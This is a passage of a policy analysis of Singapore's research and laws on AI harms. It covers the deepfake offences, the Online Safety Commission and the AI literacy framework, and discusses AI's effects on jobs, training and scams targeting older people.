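The existing law also covered more than the paper implies. Chew and colleagues wrote that prosecutors could use existing statutes against offenders, but that these did not specifically address AI-generated content. Sim (2025), in *Second Reading of the Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Bill*, told Parliament that the Penal Code already made it an offence to possess, distribute or threaten to distribute sexual deepfakes without consent if they were made by altering an existing image. The gap was in images that AI generates from scratch.

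The new provisions took effect on 17 August 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act 2025* (2026). They extend the definition of an intimate image to fully synthetic ones and make it an offence to produce any intimate image without consent. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine or both, and prison is mandatory if the image depicts a child under 14. Computer-generated child abuse material is illegal even without proof that its maker used an image of a real child. Sim also said the amendments would make clear that someone can be guilty of threatening to distribute an intimate image even if the image does not exist.

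The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, passed on 5 November 2025, also gave victims civil remedies. It covers 13 categories of harm, which the government is phasing in (Ministry of Law, *Online Safety Commission and Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025*, 2026). The five in the first phase are intimate image abuse, image-based child abuse, doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to harass them), online harassment and online stalking. A non-sexual deepfake is therefore outside the first phase unless it amounts to one of these harms.

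The Online Safety Commission opened on 29 June 2026. The Commissioner of Online Safety, who heads it, can order whoever posted the material, the administrator of a group or the platform to act, for instance by disabling access to the material or restricting an account. Ignoring an order is a crime. The Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026) adds that victims can sue all three, though administrators and platforms usually become liable only if they fail to respond reasonably to a formal notice. A court that upholds a claim for intimate image abuse must award at least S$5,000 per image or recording, so victims need not prove financial loss.

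| What Chew, Soon and Kaur asked for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An explicit crime of deepfake pornography | Largely met: producing or distributing AI-made intimate images without consent is an offence |
| No need to prove intent or awareness of harm | Not met for distribution |
| Immediate takedown orders | Largely met: the commissioner can order removal, and victims of intimate image abuse can go straight to the commission |
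| Civil damages | Met, with a minimum award per image |
| Minimum standards for how platforms respond | Partly met: some large platforms have set time limits for acting on notices |
| Clear, multilingual guidance on reporting | Partly met: the commission's website guides victims through a report, but some still want a simpler process |

### Should intent matter?

The proposal and the law still differ mainly on the offender's state of mind. Under the text reproduced in Lawplayer's *Penal Code 1871 s 377BE*, distributing an intimate image is an offence only if the person does so intentionally or knowingly, and knows or has reason to believe that the distribution is likely to cause humiliation, alarm or distress. In describing the new production offence, the Ministry of Home Affairs mentions the lack of consent but not what the producer must have known.

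Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind because punishment is meant for people who are to blame. If an offence ignored the offender's state of mind, it could cover someone who forwarded a video while honestly and reasonably believing that the person in it had agreed. The existing law on possession gives people a defence if they got an image unintentionally and took all reasonable steps as soon as they could after finding out (Lawplayer, *Penal Code 1871 s 377BM*).

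Chew and colleagues may mean a narrower change, under which prosecutors would still have to prove that the accused deliberately made or shared a sexual image of a real person, but not that he meant to hurt her or realised that he would. This is easier to defend, since people don't make fake nudes of colleagues by accident and "it was only a joke" should not be an excuse. But the phrase "reason to believe" already deals with much of this problem, because a court can convict a man who never thought about his victim's distress if he had good reason to expect it. Removing the requirement would make prosecutions simpler, though it probably wouldn't catch many more offenders who deserve punishment.

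The paper's recommendations on young offenders are also in tension. It attributes some of their offences to ignorance, and recommends education and meetings between offenders and victims who agree to take part. A strict offence would make more of these young people criminals. Courts could still choose rehabilitation over prison, but it would be better to keep the least culpable out of court.

### Offenders abroad and free expression

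However an offence is defined, it does little for victims if the police cannot reach the offender. AsiaOne's *Online Safety Commission offers hope, but victims want process simplified* (2026) describes a content creator who spent two years dealing with AI-generated TikTok videos of a stranger kissing and groping her. The harasser, who also sent her rape and death threats, lived overseas, so a Singaporean offence is of little use to her unless another country cooperates.

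Orders to platforms are the best remedy when a harasser is anonymous or overseas, because the commissioner can have a video blocked without finding the person who made it. Victims can also ask the commission to help identify an anonymous harasser so that they can sue. But a court award against someone overseas may be impossible to collect, so the right to sue a platform that ignores a notice is probably more useful. Blocking a video does not stop the harasser from making another, and to prevent that Singapore needs the international agreements that Chew and his co-authors propose.

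Quick removal puts free expression at risk. The commissioner needs only "reason to suspect" that harm has occurred before giving an order, and a platform facing criminal penalties has little incentive to defend a user's post. A complaint could therefore lead to the removal of satire, journalism or a truthful accusation. Under the Act, an eligible person can ask the commissioner to reconsider within 14 days and then appeal to an independent panel for a fee of S$200. This is a reasonable safeguard, although a topical post may have lost its value by the time the panel restores it.

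The free-expression objection is weak for sexual deepfakes of real people, because banning them would barely restrict satire or criticism. It is stronger for realistic images of fictional children, where there may be no identifiable victim. Sim replied that requiring proof of a real child would obstruct enforcement, and that the supply of such material contributes to a cycle of abuse. The first point is persuasive because prosecutors may now be unable to tell which images a model was trained on. Free expression will matter more as the government introduces the remaining eight categories, particularly if they cover statements as well as images.

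### Getting victims to use the law

Victims of online harms often do not report them. The working paper cites a survey by the Sunlight Alliance for Action in which 57% of respondents did not know where to seek help, while 43% of those who had experienced online harms did nothing because they thought acting would make no difference. Victims interviewed for the study feared that nobody would believe them or that their names would reach the press. One lawyer said that some judges treat naked photos online as urgent while others ask whether anybody is going to die. All 12 victims came from a support centre, so the study probably understates the barriers for people who never reach one.

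Chew, Soon and Chia (2025), in *Borrowing Berlo*, try to make the law itself easier to follow. They complain that Singapore's online safety statutes are an "alphabet soup" of abbreviations, and sort them with a model of communication that David Berlo published in 1960. In Berlo's model, a sender transmits a message through a channel to a receiver. The authors add feedback, by which they mean oversight, and ask which part of the chain each law acts on:

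- **Sender:** the Protection from Harassment Act punishes stalkers and people who dox others.
- **Message:** an election law of 2024 bans fake digital depictions of candidates, including deepfakes, during election periods.
- **Channel:** the Online Criminal Harms Act lets the authorities order online services to restrict criminal content.
- **Receiver:** victims can seek protection orders and damages under the harassment law. Applications for protection orders rose from 346 in 2021 to 631 in 2024.
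- **Feedback:** large social media services must report each year on their safety measures.

The scheme usefully separates the tasks of removing a video, punishing its maker and compensating its victim. It works less neatly in practice because, as the authors acknowledge, many laws act on several parts of the chain. They even classify a government minister as the "receiver" under the law against online falsehoods, which stretches a category meant for people who have been harmed and blurs the difference between laws that protect individuals and laws that give the state power over public debate.

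The authors intend the scheme as a planning tool for officials and educators, who would have to translate it into plain language. They do not test whether it helps anyone understand the law, and they wrote it before the new Act passed, promising an update afterwards. A victim mainly needs to know where to go first. For harassment or stalking, she must first complain to the platform, and can go to the commission if the platform does not respond adequately within 24 hours. For doxxing or intimate image abuse, she can go straight to the commission. The victim of a deepfake therefore has to work out which kind of harm it is, although the commission promises to redirect people who start in the wrong place.

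The commission received more than 500 reports in its first two months, mostly about doxxing and harassment, and over 90% of those it referred to platforms were resolved (Sardar, 2026, *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months*). In an interview for *500+ reports in 2 months* (Zachariah, 2026), the commissioner, Francis Ng, discussed subjects including AI-related sextortion, in which offenders threaten to release sexual images. The early figures suggest that people are willing to report harms to the new commission. To judge whether reporting works for victims of deepfakes, researchers would need to know how quickly the images were removed, how often they reappeared and how many victims still did not report them.

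## AI literacy, unequal benefits and work

In the *Unified AI Literacy Framework for Singapore*, Chew and colleagues propose a single national list of AI literacy skills, which they hope will reduce the AI divide. AI literacy is the knowledge, skills and judgement that people need to use AI and to recognise its limits and risks. The list builds on a digital literacy framework that Chew and Soon published in 2021, and it includes asserting one's rights. For example, someone who wants a platform to remove a fake image of her has to know that she can complain, and where.

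### The three levels of the AI divide

The divide has three levels, which Chew and colleagues take from a 2020 literature review by Carter, Liu and Cantrell: access to AI, the ability to use it, and what people gain or lose from it. For example, two office workers may have the same chatbot but differ in ability, because only one checks its figures before sending them to a client. That difference could lead to unequal outcomes if she wins a promotion and her colleague loses the account.

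Wide use can therefore narrow the gap in access without narrowing the others. In a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 73% of people in Singapore reported using AI regularly, the highest share among advanced economies. Chew and colleagues point out that this does not make everyone equally competent. Someone who asks AI for recipes counts the same as someone who uses it to analyse a company's accounts. Trajano and colleagues likewise found significant gaps in public awareness of AI, despite Singapore's reputation as Asia's leading smart city. In *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Computer Society Tech3 Forum*, Teo told her audience to take such rankings "with a pinch of salt" because they could breed complacency.

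Chew and colleagues also include people who don't use AI but are harmed by it, such as a retiree who gets a call from a cloned voice. The addition is sensible but doesn't fit the three levels well, because the second is about the ability to use AI. Better access wouldn't help the retiree, who needs to recognise the fraud or have a bank that stops the transfer.

### What the framework contains

The framework starts from DigComp 3.0, the European Commission's list of digital competences, and has nine components with 36 items in all. The first covers baseline skills, such as operating a phone and writing a simple prompt. Most of the others apply familiar digital skills, such as judging information and staying safe, to AI.

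The career-related component covers using AI within an occupation. For example, an insurance clerk who summarises claims with AI has to be able to recognise a wrong summary. Daniel Chan of NUS calls a similar combination of professional and AI skills "AI bilingualism", meaning the ability to think both in one's profession and in AI-assisted reasoning (NUS Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences, *A new divide at work*, 2025). The contextual component covers general capacities such as critical thinking and adaptability, which the clerk would need to decide when to send a claim to a colleague instead.

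To show how the framework could work in practice, Chew and colleagues map three commercial courses onto it. The best match is Generative AI Foundations, a certification for beginners from the company Certiport:

| Component | What a person should be able to do | Matching content in Certiport's course |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Operate devices and software, write basic prompts, interpret simple AI output | Choosing prompts for text, images and video |
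| Information | Search effectively, judge sources, draw out the main ideas | Verifying an AI output |
| Safety | Protect data and privacy, know the risks of particular AI systems | Data privacy, legal implications, risks |
| Communication and collaboration | Work with others through AI, assert rights, manage an online identity | None |
| Content creation and computational thinking | Create and edit with AI, respect copyright, give a computer instructions | Refining prompts, choosing a suitable tool |
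| Problem-solving | Identify a need and adapt technology to meet it | None |
| Career-related competences | Use specialised AI and assess its output within a given field | None |
| Contextual competences | Solve problems, think critically, adapt, act ethically, keep learning | None |
| Ethics | Apply principles such as fairness, decide whether to trust or override an output | Recognising possible bias |

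Adding the other two courses, an AI module from the ICDL Foundation and Microsoft's AI Fluency path, fills none of the four empty rows. According to the mapping, someone could finish all three courses without learning to use AI in their own job.

The mapping is partly a matter of judgement, though. Microsoft's course includes drafting emails, planning projects and studying how AI affects different jobs, which could count towards communication and career skills. The authors do count its lesson on milestones in the history of AI as information search, although the link is weak. A syllabus also can't show whether students learn what the course is meant to teach.

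Commercial courses can also promote the provider's own products, a drawback the mapping does not cover. In GovInsider's *AI training needs to move from being product-centred to outcome-driven*, Laurence Liew of AI Singapore, the national AI programme, described big technology firms' training as "a means to get customers onto their platforms". Two of the seven modules in Microsoft's path teach people to use Copilot, its own assistant.

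The framework is useful as a checklist for officials but less suitable as a benchmark, because it sets no levels of proficiency, even though Chew and colleagues ask for clear expectations about how learners should progress. Problem-solving and ethics each appear in two places, while career-related competences, which they treat as essential, get only one item. The framework also has little on delegation beyond a general reference to human oversight, whereas a draft framework they reviewed from the European Commission and the OECD has a whole domain on handing tasks to AI responsibly. As AI agents spread, knowing what to delegate and when to check the result may matter more than knowing how to write a prompt.

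Chew (2024) had already proposed a much shorter list in *Four everyday AI competencies to make Singapore's Smart Nation 2.0 work*, three days after the launch of Smart Nation 2.0. The title presents everyday skills as necessary for the national plan to succeed, whereas the 2026 framework also includes skills for particular occupations. Four competencies are easier for the public to remember than 36 items, so the shorter list would probably work better for a public campaign and the longer one for planning.

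### How fragmented is the training?

Chew and colleagues compared four national efforts with the five areas of DigComp. The four are the education ministry's plan for schools, the Digital Skills for Life framework, a cybersecurity programme for students and the National Library Board's campaign on checking sources. All four cover information and safety, but only the ministry's plan also covers communication, content creation and problem-solving. They conclude that provision is fragmented and that Singapore needs a common framework.

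Programmes can reasonably have different aims, and a cybersecurity agency's leaflet on deepfakes doesn't need to teach people to make videos. The comparison also leaves out AI Singapore's programmes, because too little about their content was public. The paper separately discusses SkillsFuture for the Digital Workplace, a state training scheme that includes hands-on use of AI at work. The gap is therefore smaller for people in work than the comparison suggests. It is more serious for adults who have left school and have no employer to train them.

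Recent policy has done most for people still in education. In 2026 the education ministry announced four pillars for schools, which Assumption English School's *AI Literacy* lists as learning about AI, learning to use it, learning with it and learning "beyond" it. All higher-education courses are to include baseline AI skills by 2027, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore to embed baseline AI skills across all higher education courses* (2026). Desmond Lee, the education minister, stressed that students must still master their own discipline and professional judgement, and Chew and his co-authors make a similar point. The government also aims to develop 100,000 "tech-fluent" workers by 2029, according to Synapxe's *Living with AI*.

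In July, participants in AI Singapore's *2nd AI Ready ASEAN National Policy Roundtable Report* (2026) were still asking for a national AI literacy benchmark and compulsory teaching of responsible use. They were also uneasy about research linking frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking among people aged 17 to 25.

That worry raises the question of when people should not use AI, which the framework largely omits. Lim (2025), in *How not to use AI is a skill Singapore must master*, considers knowing this as vital as knowing how to use AI. A commentary in IPS Commons goes further, arguing that Singapore should decide what type of Smart Nation it wants before it turns to AI literacy in schools. Chew and colleagues write in their conclusion that people should be able to decide "whether AI should be used", but none of their 36 items clearly covers that decision. A student who lets a chatbot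 write every essay could satisfy much of the list while losing the critical thinking that the list also includes.

### Who is most exposed at work?

Chew and colleagues identify women, freelancers and new graduates as the groups AI affects disproportionately. They report that 9.6% of female-dominated jobs in high-income countries are at high risk of exposure to AI, compared with 3.5% of male-dominated jobs. The figures come from a 2025 International Labour Organization paper and seem to be the shares of all working women and men who hold highly exposed jobs, not shares of jobs dominated by one sex. Clerical work accounts for much of the difference between women and men.

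Exposure means AI could do many of a job's tasks, and employers may respond by cutting jobs or giving staff other work. The authors also cite the World Economic Forum's estimate that AI and information processing will create 11 million jobs by 2030 and displace nine million. That net gain of two million is compatible with their concern, since it would do little for a clerk who cannot do the new jobs.

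For new graduates, Chew and colleagues rely on a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University. After controlling for changes affecting whole firms, the researchers found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 16% between 2021 and 2025. The control makes a general slump at particular companies a less likely explanation. Chew and colleagues take the result as a reason to teach transferable skills, but the study is not evidence that better-prepared graduates escape the decline.

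Singapore shows similar signs, but the cause is harder to establish. *The fresh grad job is now a third-year job*, a 2026 commentary from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, puts graduates' full-time employment "firmly below pre-pandemic levels" and describes internships as becoming a prerequisite for entry-level jobs. It also lists other pressures on hiring, including high interest rates, American tariffs and an energy shock. In May, Parliament debated how to avoid "jobless growth". Kok (2026), in *AI will affect jobs unevenly. Singapore's response must be just as targeted*, warned that generative AI might weaken career ladders and that the country could not leave the effect on workers entirely to the market.

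Chew's research on young workers began before generative AI. *Early-career continuity is a competitive advantage*, by Chew and Chua, draws on Youth Steps, a study they lead that followed more than 3,000 young Singaporeans from 2017 to 2022. They write that new entrants to the workforce are taking longer to establish themselves even though employers are competing for skilled staff. The study ended too early to measure the effect of chatbots on hiring, but it shows that the economic cycle matters. According to the National Youth Council's *What are some employment concerns youths face*, participants rated their employability higher in 2021 than in 2020, as Singapore recovered from the pandemic.

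Chew and Chua address employers, which may be the more promising approach. People develop much of their professional judgement in their first jobs, by doing routine work and having it corrected. Laurel Teo, who heads the society and culture cluster at IPS, describes the fear as one of AI "smothering careers in their cradle" in *Protecting the endangered species known as entry-level workers* (2025). If companies give the routine work to AI, a course in critical thinking will be a poor substitute for the lost experience. Subsidised traineeships, or commitments from firms to keep hiring beginners, would address the problem more directly.

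### Does training help?

The best evidence in Chew's work comes from a pilot with own-account workers, who are self-employed people without paid employees. These workers made up about 10% of Singapore's workforce and ranged from taxi drivers to designers. *Digital Capacity Building for Own-Account Workers in Singapore* (Soon, Chew and Tan, 2024) describes the pilot, in which 52 of them took a five-day digital skills course in April and May 2023. Half of the participants did creative work and half worked in sales and marketing. They answered surveys before the course, immediately after it and six months later.

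By the end, participants rated themselves significantly better at 10 of the 11 skills that both groups had learned. Seven of those 10 ratings rose straight after the course and then levelled off. Their average agreement that digital technology had helped them find work rose from 3.79 to 4.13.

These results are encouraging, but they reflect how capable participants felt. The researchers did not test participants' skills or report changes in their earnings, and they had no untrained group for comparison. Some of the improvement might have come from ordinary practice, as Soon and colleagues acknowledge for the skills that improved gradually. The course taught general digital skills, so the results are only indirect evidence for AI training.

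Participants reported significant improvement on 15 of 16 tasks. The exception was the problem-solving task, which the researchers classed as contextual. A single item in a small study proves little, but it fits the common experience that judgement is harder to teach than software skills. Chew and his co-authors later made contextual competences a main part of the 2026 framework without evidence that short courses can improve them.

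Soon and colleagues also warn of a "one and done" attitude among Singaporeans, because participants' average willingness to spend time on digital skills fell from 4.56 to 4.25. Their willingness to spend money did not change, and they considered learning these skills almost as important as before. People who have just finished a five-day course may sensibly feel they can wait before taking another, and 52 volunteers cannot represent the attitudes of a country.

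Interviews for the same study suggest a simpler explanation for low take-up. A freelancer who spends a day in class may lose a day's income, and the companies that hire her seldom pay for training. Many interviewees also struggled to work out which skills they lacked or to find a suitable course on the government's portal. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Why 'own account' workers struggle to undergo training* points out that existing schemes mostly target employees. Its proposals include personalised recommendations and a collective to support the self-employed. Paying people for time spent in training would address the lost income more directly.

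### Scams on older people

Evidence that literacy prevents harm is thinner still. Chew and colleagues write that American losses from AI-enabled fraud against older people rose from $840 million in 2019 to $4.9 billion in 2024. They cite the FBI's annual report on internet crime, but the totals appear to cover all the internet crime that people aged 60 and over reported, whether or not the criminals used AI. The 2019 figure strongly suggests this, because cheap tools for cloning voices and faces barely existed then. The increase therefore doesn't show how much AI contributed.

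The paper suggests that low AI literacy may explain why older people are vulnerable, citing a press release from iProov, a company that sells biometric verification. According to the release's headline, only 0.1% of people could accurately detect deepfakes. If that is even roughly right, almost nobody can spot them, so this inability cannot explain why older people in particular lose money. Another possible reason is that they have more savings to steal.

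This affects what courses should teach. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency advises people to assess the message, analyse the sound and picture, and authenticate the content with tools. Looking for visual flaws becomes less useful as deepfakes improve. However convincing the fake is, it still works to ask why a supposed grandson needs money within the hour and to call him back on a known number.

### Who should carry the burden?

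A national literacy programme can make people responsible for dangers they did not create, an objection Chew and colleagues anticipate. They state that literacy cannot replace regulation or institutional accountability, and cannot by itself remove structural inequality. The framework, they write, "clarifies what individuals can reasonably be equipped to do", while institutions, platforms and policymakers share responsibility for making AI safe.

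The reply is sound in principle, but some of the items place too much responsibility on individuals. Under one, people are meant to take measures to ensure that organisations collect, use, share and delete their data only with informed consent. Users can refuse to hand over their data, but they cannot check whether a company has deleted it. Ensuring deletion requires a legal duty and a regulator with the power to inspect.

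Employment policy raises the same issue. *As AI reshapes entry-level work, fresh grads must prepare for 'third-year job'* (Pathmanathan, 2026) reports that the minister Jeffrey Siow said Singapore's approach is to "protect the person, not to protect the job". This is reasonable if the state helps people into new work, since preserving obsolete jobs is expensive and usually fails. It becomes harsh if the help is mainly courses that people must choose and fit into their own time. A speaker in a Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2025) interview noted that early versions of SkillsFuture gave individuals credits to study what they wanted, and called for more focus on enterprises, particularly smaller ones. Employers know which tasks they plan to automate, so they are better placed than their workers to judge what those workers should learn next.
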